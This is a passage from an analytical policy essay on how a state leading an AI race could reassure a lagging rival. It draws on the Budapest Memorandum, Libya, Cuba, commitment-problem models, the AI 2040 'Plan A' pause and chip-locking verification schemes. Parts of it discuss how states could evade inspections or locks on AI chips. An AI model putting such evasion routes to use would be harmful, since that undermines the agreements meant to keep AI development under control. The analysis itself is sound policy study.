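In the first four rows, the leader is the danger, so its promise to defend the laggard would not help. Another country could promise to help, but few could stand up to a state with overwhelmingly better AI. The leader's positive guarantees to its own allies may even frighten the laggard, because they often bring troops and missiles closer to the laggard's borders.

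A leader with no plans to attack gives up almost nothing by making a negative guarantee, which is a great advantage over paying money. The leader in the worked example would not pay 42.9 to any loser, but it could offer a promise of safety worth that much to the laggard.

The laggard would still have to believe the guarantee. Suppose, as before, that fear of domination accounts for 60 of the gap of 100 between defeat and victory, and that a reliable guarantee would remove that fear. If the leader promises safety to any loser, and a disaster would make the promise worthless, the laggard holds back only if it sees at least a 71 percent chance that the leader will keep its word. If the promise covers only a loser that did not gamble, a 26 percent chance is enough. But this narrower promise is also a threat against a state that gambles, and the leader could falsely accuse the laggard of gambling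 as an excuse to attack.

### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, although Moscow kept the missile launch codes. Ukraine asked for three things in return for giving up the weapons, according to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022). Russia agreed to compensate it for the enriched uranium in the warheads, and the United States agreed to pay for dismantling the long-range missiles. The third request was for security, which Russia, Britain and the United States addressed in the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994), signed in Budapest on 5 December.

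| Point | What the three powers promised Ukraine | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Negative |
| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows | Negative |
| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to gain advantages over it | Negative |
| 4 | To seek immediate Security Council action to help it if it faces aggression in which nuclear weapons are used | Positive, but very limited |
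| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joins a nuclear state in attacking them or their allies | Negative |
| 6 | To consult, together with Ukraine, if a question arises about these commitments | Neither |

The Budapest Memorandum did not commit anyone to defend Ukraine. Its only promise of help applied to nuclear aggression, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. The English title refers to "assurances", a word the Americans preferred because they used "guarantees" for commitments to fight for an ally. The equally valid Russian and Ukrainian versions use the word for "guarantees". Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* points out that the document has no mechanism to activate its promises and no ratification procedure. Kazakhstan and Belarus received the same assurances, according to Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear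 Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*.

Russia seized and annexed Crimea in February and March 2014, then armed separatists in eastern Ukraine. These actions broke the memorandum's first two promises. Ukraine asked for consultations, but Russia's foreign minister did not join the American, British and Ukrainian ministers who met in Paris. President Putin suggested that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia but did not send troops to fight, which the memorandum did not require. Ukraine registered the document with the United Nations that October, almost twenty years after signing it.

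Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The United States and Britain then gave Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money, far more than they had promised in 1994.

Ukraine may have been right to give up its nuclear weapons, because keeping them would have meant taking control of them from Moscow and maintaining them at great expense, with both Russia and the United States opposed. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep them, since a nuclear deterrent was its only reliable protection against Russia. The Budapest Memorandum was weak because the country most likely to attack Ukraine was one of its guarantors, and the other two had promised very little if that happened. A state losing an AI race would be in a similar position and might have no other guarantor. It might give up less than Ukraine did, though, because it could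 keep its engineers and computers while holding back from deploying an untested system.

### Libya and Cuba

In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya, which had been far from building a bomb, handed over centrifuge parts and a bomb design that it had bought from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations two years later. American officials had indicated that they wanted Libya to change its policies, not its government, but the United States signed no treaty promising never to attack.

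In February 2011, Libyans rose up against their ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, who sent troops against them. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO air strikes helped the rebels win. The rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October. Days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 bargain had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it.

That account was convenient for North Korea, which already had the bomb and wanted to keep it. The revolt began inside Libya, and Gaddafi might not have had a working weapon by 2011 even without the bargain. Western governments could also argue that they had kept their promise to reward him for disarming and had intervened later for a different reason. But this would hardly reassure another ruler who was thinking of disarming. A leading state may be unwilling to promise that it will stand aside whatever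 a government does to its own people, and rulers who expect unrest will notice if a guarantee lacks that promise.

Promises between enemies sometimes last. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy told the Soviet Union that the United States would not invade Cuba if the Soviets removed their missiles. The pledge never became a formal treaty, partly because Fidel Castro refused the inspections that Kennedy wanted, but no American president invaded Cuba in the next six decades. The CIA continued to plot against Castro's life, however, so the pledge left him exposed to the third danger in the table above.

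### Guarantees between allies

Most research on security guarantees concerns countries that a great power promised to defend. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combine a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They find that guarantees make the countries that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

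*In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) examines Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all took steps towards nuclear weapons to some degree despite American guarantees. This is compatible with Bleek and Lorber's result, since a guarantee can lower the chance of a weapons programme without eliminating it. The guarantee also has to remain believable. South Korea began its programme after President Nixon decided to withdraw about 20,000 American troops.

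*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy's study of West Germany from 1954 to 1969, suggests that a protector may have to threaten to abandon an ally, as well as protect it, to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. The guarantee then works as a benefit the ally keeps only if it forgoes these weapons.

It is hard to know how much of the statistical effect comes from the guarantees themselves. Great powers may protect the countries in most danger, which would otherwise be the most likely to want nuclear weapons. That would make the guarantees look less effective than they are. If great powers insist on restraint before they offer protection, the guarantees would look too effective.

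These findings transfer poorly to a race between rivals. West Germany feared the Soviet Union, and the United States had its own reasons to keep the Soviet Union out, including the many American soldiers stationed in West Germany. In a race, the laggard fears the leader, which is the state making the promise. The leader cannot threaten to abandon a country it does not protect, so withdrawing a negative guarantee (a promise not to attack) would amount to threatening an attack, which could provoke the gamble the guarantee was meant to prevent.

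### The rulers' own fate

A guarantee that makes a country safe may not protect its rulers. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, compares what happened to the rulers of democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes after wars. In a mixed regime, several groups compete for power, but much of the population has no say. Goemans distinguishes rulers who stayed in power, those who only lost office, and those who also suffered exile, prison or death.

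Only the rulers of mixed regimes were likely to lose office and suffer further punishment whether their country lost moderately or disastrously, so they had little reason to accept a moderate defeat and preferred to keep fighting in the hope of winning. Goemans finds that wars with a losing mixed regime lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides. His book *War and Punishment* (2000) applies the argument to Germany, Russia, France and Britain in the First World War.

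An example with invented numbers can show why such a ruler fights on. Suppose that settling now means a moderate defeat, while fighting on brings a 20 percent chance of victory and an 80 percent chance of disastrous defeat. A ruler is safe if she avoids prison and death, as she always does after a victory.

| Regime | Safe after a moderate defeat | Safe after a disastrous defeat | Safe if she fights on |
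|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 95% | 90% | 92% |
| Dictatorship | 80% | 10% | 28% |
| Mixed regime | 20% | 10% | 28% |

The first two rulers are safer if they settle. The third is safer if she fights on, even though doing so will probably bring disaster to her country. An offer of refuge abroad would change her choice if it raised her chance of safety after a settlement above 28 percent, but only if the offer were limited to rulers who settle. If refuge gave her a 60 percent chance of safety after any defeat, fighting on would raise that chance to 68 percent, so she would still fight. An unconditional payment to a losing state has the same weakness.

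Goemans counts exile as a punishment, but for a ruler who would otherwise go to prison it is an escape. That escape became less reliable in 1998, when British police arrested Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) found that before then, rulers who had presided over atrocities went into exile about as often as other rulers, but that they have since been about six times less likely to do so.

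Krcmaric's later book concludes that rulers responsible for atrocities are more likely to fight to the end of a civil war if they see no safe exile, according to a review in The Foreign Service Journal (2021). His main example is Gaddafi, who fought on in 2011 although several countries offered him refuge. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest that June. This one case cannot establish that the lack of safe exile was the cause, and Gaddafi may have refused to leave out of pride or because he still expected to win.

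Other research supports this conclusion. In a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, Prorok found that leaders responsible for their side's part in the war were less likely to end it or make concessions. Croco's *Peace at What Price?* (2015) finds that leaders who took their country into a war are also more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win it. The pattern is less clear for rebel leaders. Kim's working paper *The Narrowing Path* (2024), which covers 1989 to 2017, finds that the threat of international justice made rebel leaders implicated in serious abuses more likely to seek exile, though fewer countries were open to them.

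Most of this evidence on exile comes from civil wars, in which the winner may soon be able to capture the ruler. A leader can lose a technology race and stay in office, and dictators often survive even military disasters. The Cato Institute's *Why Putin May Endure* gives the example of Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser, who lost a war to Israel in 1967 and stayed in power until he died three years later. The United States is a democracy and China is probably closer to Goemans's dictatorships, so neither is the kind of mixed regime he found most prone to gamble. Still, a government could come to resemble one if defeat split its ruling party, or if its rivals used AI to stir up opposition.

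The leader could promise the laggard's rulers that it would not fund their opponents or seek to put them on trial. But Krcmaric argues in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018) that the threat of prosecution should deter atrocities as well as prolong wars, so a promise of impunity would weaken that deterrent. The leader also cannot protect rulers from their own citizens without helping to repress those citizens, for instance by supplying AI for surveillance. Rulers who championed the race may be the hardest to reassure, since the public would blame them for losing it. A successor could accept the same terms more easily.

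### Pledges about AI

Most proposals for security guarantees in an AI race are still outlines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill 2025) argues that agreements to share power after artificial general intelligence arrives are feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly speeds up research. It also suggests spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, so that no one group gains extreme power. This might reassure America's allies, but it would offer little to China.

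The simplest pledge would be to respect the loser's sovereignty. The UN Charter already forbids countries from attacking one another, so a general promise would add little. A useful pledge would list the acts it ruled out, such as breaking into the loser's military networks or using AI to run secret political campaigns in the country, and the consequences of a breach.

A security guarantee would also have to work quickly. MacAskill imagines the twentieth century with technology advancing ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the United States would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. An agreement to consult, like the sixth point of the Budapest Memorandum, may be worthless at that speed, so states would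 have to settle their responses in advance.

A second kind of pledge would limit the use of AI against nuclear forces. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement lowers the risk that a machine starts a war, but it still allows a human to order an AI system to hunt for the other side's submarines.

A closer precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their missile defences. Each left itself open to retaliation so that the other would not fear a first strike. Each side could observe the other's radars and launchers by satellite, which made cheating difficult. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

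Limits on defences could matter a lot to a laggard with a modest arsenal. Suppose it has 300 warheads and the leader strikes first. The percentages below are invented, and the last column assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'.

| Situation | Destroyed in the first strike | Survivors stopped by defences | Warheads that reach the leader, on average | Chance that none does |
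|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI | 80% | 20% | 48 | Almost zero |
| AI improves both strike and defences | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 30% |
| The same, but a treaty limits defences | 98% | 20% | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| The same without a treaty, but the laggard hides its forces better | 90% | 80% | 6 | 0.2% |

In the second row, a reckless leader might think it could get away with an attack. Either a treaty or better hiding removes most of that temptation. The danger is probably greater than the table shows, because one successful attack on the laggard's command network could stop every warhead at once. A treaty could not easily prevent that, since inspectors can count interceptors but cannot see every piece of software that might break into a network.

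### Leaving the loser able to retaliate

The guarantee in the fourth row does not depend on the leader keeping a promise. The laggard can build more mobile launchers and keep its command network isolated, and the leader only has to tolerate this. Retaliation need not be nuclear. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects through cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on its data centres.

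But the ability to retaliate protects a state against only some of the dangers it fears. A threat to destroy cities is believable as a response to conquest, but much less so as a response to trade pressure or a secret political campaign. The protection is also unconditional, because a laggard keeps its missiles after a failed gamble. It could even make a gamble look safer by shielding the laggard from punishment.

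A more basic objection is that a sufficiently advanced winner could ignore any retaliation. It might disable every missile before launch, or hide its data centres and build so many copies that sabotage would have no effect. The loser would then be protected only as long as the winner wished. One reply is that guarantees matter most before the winner becomes that advanced, because the losing side decides whether to gamble while both sides can still hurt each other.

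That reply is only partly right, since the laggard will also think about what comes later. Suppose again that lasting safety would be worth 60 to it, and that it values each year of safety 10 percent less than the year before. To stop the gamble, a reliable guarantee offered only to cautious losers must last about three years after the leader wins, and one offered to any loser must last about 12. If the laggard discounts each year by only 3 percent, the guarantees must last about 10 and 41 years. A temporary guarantee may therefore satisfy an elderly ruler who thinks mainly of the next few years, but not a government that plans for later generations.

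The laggard may also act early if it sees that its deterrent is about to become useless. To avoid this, a leader would try to slow the change, for example by holding back new missile defences, and would not boast about how soon it could disarm its rival. Some uncertainty also helps, because a leader that has probably found every submarine, but cannot be sure, still risks losing several cities if it attacks. The point at which it could safely ignore retaliation may therefore come later than its engineers expect.

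## Whether either side would keep the bargain

Most of what a leader can offer a laggard is a promise about how it will behave after winning, when the laggard will have little power to punish it for cheating. The laggard promises to hold back in the meantime, but could secretly break that promise. Two governments that would both gain from the bargain might therefore refuse it out of mutual distrust.

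### Why a rising power breaks its word

Political scientists have studied this problem mainly to explain wars. Fighting destroys some of what two states are fighting over, so both could do better by dividing it in advance, in line with their chances of winning. James Fearon argued in 1995 that they sometimes fight anyway because they cannot commit to a division, which is called the commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when this problem leads to war.

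In Powell's model, two states divide wealth that arrives each year. One is weak now but growing stronger. To keep its rival from attacking before the balance of power shifts, the rising state has to offer at least as much as the rival would get by fighting. It may not be able to give that much at once, so it has to promise the rest for later years. But by then it will be stronger, and it won't settle for less than it could take by force. The rival knows this, so it doesn't believe any promise that would leave the rising state with less than that.

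Let *B* be the present value of all the wealth, and *D* what the declining state could secure by fighting now. The rising state could secure *R* now and *R′* next year, and a dollar next year is worth δ today. The states fight when:

δ*R′* − *R* > *B* − (*R* + *D*)

The left side is the size of the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of the prize and both states care about the distant future. The declining state then attacks if it expects its rival's chance of winning a war to rise by more than 25 percentage points, even if neither state has misjudged the other.

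In an AI race, the laggard's gamble takes the place of war. In the worked example, if the laggard gambles, the leader expects 60 of the 100 at stake and the laggard expects 20, so caution saves 20. If the laggard holds back, the leader wins 95 percent of the time and would expect 95 if it could keep the whole prize. The leader's gain of 35 would exceed the 20 saved and leave the laggard with an expected 5, so the laggard gambles. The bargain would survive only if something stopped a winning leader from keeping more than 84.2 of the 100.

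### How well an AI race fits the model

The model assumes a large, rapid shift in power. Fearon himself doubts that AI will cause one between nuclear powers. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. The attacker could not test its plan, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, the winner could not safely invade the loser, however rich the winner became, but the loser's missiles would do little to protect its share of the income.

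The laggard's beliefs also matter. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, points out that a government may act on its fear of a disarming strike even if such a strike is technically impossible.

The winner would also need something to gain from breaking its promise. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that AI could create so much wealth that a modest share of it would be worth more than a state could expect from winning a destructive race. A winner that rich might keep paying because it would hardly notice the cost. It would worry more about a promise that let its old rival rebuild its power.

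Another assumption is that nobody can enforce the deal. Other countries might stop trusting a winner that cheated, but this would deter it only if it still needed them. Ukraine's experience shows that a written assurance offers little protection against the state that gave it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to provide new ways of enforcing treaties, which might let states make commitments they cannot make today. But the laggard has to decide whether to gamble before those tools exist, and the winner would probably be the one to build them.

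Finally, the declining state must be able to act before its chance disappears. If that state is already too far behind to gamble, the leader can break its word without provoking a response.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China should promise each other, while each still thinks it might lose, that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think a state would value a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources more than a 20 percent chance of having everything.

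This is because most of what a government wants, such as safety and prosperity, takes only part of the world's resources. If a government's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, it needs four times as much to be twice as satisfied. A 20 percent chance of everything is then worth the same to it as a guaranteed 4 percent. The table applies the same assumption to other odds, with disaster worth nothing to either side.

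| Chances of winning (leader, laggard) | Smallest sure share the leader would accept | Smallest sure share the laggard would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80%, 20% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95%, 5% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 60%, 20%, with a 20% chance of disaster | 36% | 4% | 60% |

When the two states are level, each wants insurance against defeat, so they have plenty to bargain over. In the third row, the leader hardly needs insurance and would give up less than a tenth of the prize. A losing state therefore has little left to offer except its restraint. The last row assumes the laggard gambles, with the odds from the worked example. The leader would accept a far smaller share of the prize there, because the deal would protect it from the gamble as well as from defeat.

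The argument is weaker if governments care mainly about power over each other. A state with 20 percent of the world's power, facing a rival with 80 percent, might feel no safer than it would with 5 percent. It may also be late for such a deal, since Trump has already cited the American lead as his reason for not working more closely with China.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that signing early does not make the winner keep its promise later, because once a state has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share. An early agreement is useful mainly because it gives both sides time to set up a way to bind the winner before either is strong enough to refuse.

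### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, describes an agreement of this kind in detail. The scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation to governments, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI systems match the best human experts, and resume in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

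During the pause, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Companies may train models only in audited facilities and must open their research to scrutiny. The plan makes the pause temporary because, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a permanent one would probably collapse within years or decades, possibly at a worse moment for restarting the race, and a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed.

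The plan appeals to a laggard mainly because the leader stops too. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners. But a laggard six months behind when the pause began would still be behind when it ended. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal because it explains how governments would watch and threaten each other's computers but gives no procedures for making decisions. A laggard would want to know who decides when to restart and what it would receive if it then lost.

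### Ways to bind the winner

In the worked example, a laggard with only 30 percent trust in the leader would need a promise of 52.6, payable after defeat. Paying in instalments would not spare the laggard from having to trust the leader for a large sum. Only payments still to come discourage a gamble, and just before the leader wins, all of those would be due after its victory.

Paying in instalments therefore depends on power shifting gradually, so that the laggard can still respond if a payment doesn't arrive. Powell describes a 1996 model by Fearon in which a state gives up territory piece by piece, and each piece makes its rival stronger. If each piece changes the balance only slightly, the two never fight, although the weaker state gets no more at each step than it would by fighting. But if one piece, such as a mountain pass, suddenly makes the rival much stronger, they may go to war.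 In Powell's version, where war destroys 20 percent of the prize, the rival's chance of winning must jump by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. A breakthrough in AI could have an effect that large.

Alternatively, a third country could hold money or chips where the winner cannot reach them, and release them to a laggard that had kept its word. This assumes that the third country can judge the laggard's conduct fairly and resist pressure from the winner. The arrangement would also cover only assets that exist before the race ends, which excludes most of the leader's future income from AI.

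Plan A would place Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that either government could easily destroy the other's computers but would expect to lose its own in return. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that these exposed assets could tempt a government to strike first, seize them or destroy them during a false alarm. Powell's model supports this concern. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, patient states can fail to reach a settlement once striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points compared with being struck first. The threat of losing its data centres would also deter the winner less if it came to need far fewer computers.

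The two states could instead share control of the computers. In *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips that each carry a second, tamper-resistant processor that enforces agreed rules. The rules would expire after a set time, and the chips would lock unless the approving states signed a new version. A loser whose signature was required could then shut down the winner's data centres by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome such a veto as a way to make powerful states share the benefits fairly.

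This assumes that neither side can find a way around the locks. To build trust, rival states could each supply one of two processors for every chip, and the chip would work only with signed approval from both states. But a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, the states could let a single signature extend the old rules, but then a government might quietly keep using rules that the others had agreed to tighten. The winner might also use its better AI to find a flaw in the design, or build new chips without the locks.

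The leader could also leave the laggard able to resume racing, which is what sustains the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model of shared discoveries. The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose would give the laggard another kind of leverage. Both depend on the laggard noticing cheating and responding while it can still catch or stop the leader. Resuming the race is also dangerous. Aarne and Petrie warn that if an agreement only monitors computers, both states will have many ready when it fails and could immediately use them for banned work.

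### Catching a secret gamble

A leader that shares benefits only with a cautious laggard has to know whether the laggard was cautious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China, would limit the computation used to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. People could keep using existing AI applications, so a country that complied would not lose the benefits it already had.

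Tracking chips is easiest at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that several states should watch production, test the chips independently and distribute them at random, so that nobody could arrange to buy a batch with hidden flaws. If inspectors took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one chip from a compromised batch of 1,000. But these checks would not find stockpiles of old chips or hidden factories. If smuggled chips supply anywhere near the estimated 22 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing power, any register of chips would start with large gaps.

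Inspectors would find it harder to catch a laggard that had already trained its system and only needed to deploy it. Training an advanced model in secret takes many chips, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could break rules on deployment after compromising only a few. A state with a promising but untested system could therefore gamble with very little warning. Inspectors would have to control access to the system itself, for instance by keeping its weights in a facility that both states guard.

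Governments may refuse that kind of access. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would see both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is more hopeful about some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. He also argues that research now could make later inspections cheaper and less intrusive.

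### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Detection helps only if the leader has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how that time changes during a pause like the one in Plan A. In the model, the follower (the laggard here) starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, and this learning at first supplies 81 percent of its progress.

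If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it as the gap closes. The follower therefore takes longer than six months to catch up. In a simple version of the model, its original lag grows by a factor of:

(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

Here *u* is the speed at which the follower learns from the leader divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, the factor is 2, so the leader has 12 months before a follower that secretly keeps working catches up.

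The time a secret project would need to reach the leader's level shrinks during the pause, even if both countries obey it. They stop developing more capable systems but continue to install computers, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore advances faster. One that starts 24 months into the pause needs 5.74 months to catch up.

Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In his example, a government values a pause that both countries keep at 2.5, and an open race at 1, so cooperation gains it 1.5. A government that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2. If its rival finds out in time, the two go back to racing and it receives 1. Monitoring that yields an average of *m* discoveries a month catches a cheat within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay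 if:

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / *w*, or about 0.383/*w*

Each country pays 27*m* for the monitoring. It accepts the agreement only if that is no more than the 1.5 it gains, so *m* cannot exceed 0.0556. The least monitoring that deters cheating reaches this limit when *w*, the time the leader has to respond, is 6.89 months. If the leader has less time, deterring cheating costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

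| Months into the pause | Months the leader has to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Is it below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation is possible until month 18.9. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a violation, the limit falls to month 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start, and if it costs half as much, cooperation is possible through month 31.8. The model stops there because a project that began any later would not catch up before the end of Gan's 36-month pause.

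The countries can also prolong cooperation by agreeing to do the same amount of safety research. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a fully observed pause by about a third. In his example, that reduction makes cooperation more valuable, and it lasts until month 25.5.

Plan A's pause lasts five years, so on these numbers it would need much cheaper monitoring or some other way to keep the time to respond from shrinking so quickly. Limiting the growth of computing power is an obvious candidate, because that growth shortens the time to respond. Gan finds that if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

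### A stronger laggard is harder to watch

Gan's results show a drawback to keeping the follower competitive. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. The agreement then never begins at the original monitoring cost, though it could if monitoring cost half as much. A leader that hands over chips to show good faith may therefore make the follower's promise harder to check.

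A benefit that does not help the follower catch up could make cooperation last longer. Suppose the leader promises to pay the follower 0.2 from its own gain if the follower complies to the end. By Gan's formulas, the follower then has less reason to cheat, and cooperation lasts until about month 26 instead of 18.9. If the payment is more than about 0.24, the agreement fails, because the leader gains too little to pay for the monitoring that would keep it honest. This calculation assumes that the follower trusts the promise and that the leader's own secret breakout would always take 12 months to become decisive.

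Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and they strongly affect the dates. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring in his model would catch only 32 percent of secret projects in time. That would make cheating unprofitable on average, but a leader that feared a disaster would want better odds. Raising the detection rate to 80 percent would lower each country's payoff by about 3.6, more than twice what it gains from the agreement.

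The threat to resume racing can also lack credibility. Gan uses catastrophe risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which an open race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At those risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than race against it. No amount of monitoring deters the follower until safety research has made a race less dangerous, so cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

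The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheated from the start would pull ahead, but the leader would restart and still reach the final stage first. A reader of a critique of Plan A by the research group Forethought pointed out that it is unclear how quickly a cheat could gain a decisive advantage.

### When a leader would join

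A leader that expects to win may not want a treaty even if everyone would keep it. Aarne and Petrie compare the two choices by giving the treaty a value of 1 and both defeat and disaster a value of 0. If winning is worth *v*, an open race ends in disaster with probability *P*, and the leader otherwise wins with probability *q*, the leader should join when:

*v*(1 − *P*)*q* < 1

They suggest 1.5 for *v* and at least 10 percent for *P*. The same formula shows whether a state would break a treaty it had already joined, with *q* now its chance of winning if it cheats first. With those values, the treaty holds as long as that chance is below 74 percent, and quick detection would help keep it below that level.

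Aarne and Petrie say that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join the treaty. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, it would narrowly refuse, because racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than the treaty. The table shows how high the risk would have to be for the leader to join, and how much higher if it also had to give the laggard a tenth of the treaty's value to the leader.

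| Leader's chance of winning if there is no disaster | Risk of disaster above which it joins an equal treaty | The same, if it also gives up a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | It always joins | It always joins |
| 80% | 17% | 25% |
| 95% | 30% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could make concessions to persuade a reluctant leader. That would be the reverse of reassurance, and a state that already feared defeat might have little to offer. They acknowledge that their model makes treaties look somewhat more stable than they are, because most governments would prefer defeat by a human rival to a catastrophe that destroyed everyone.

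The leader's decision depends heavily on what it expects the laggard to do without a treaty. In the worked example, if the leader expects caution, it sees a 95 percent chance of winning and no risk of disaster, so racing is worth 1.43 and it refuses the treaty. If it expects a gamble, its overall chance of winning falls to 60 percent and racing is worth only 0.9. The leader would then join, and could give up as much as a tenth of the treaty's value to get the laggard's agreement. The laggard therefore has to convince the leader both that it would gamble without a treaty and that it would keep a promise not to gamble under one.
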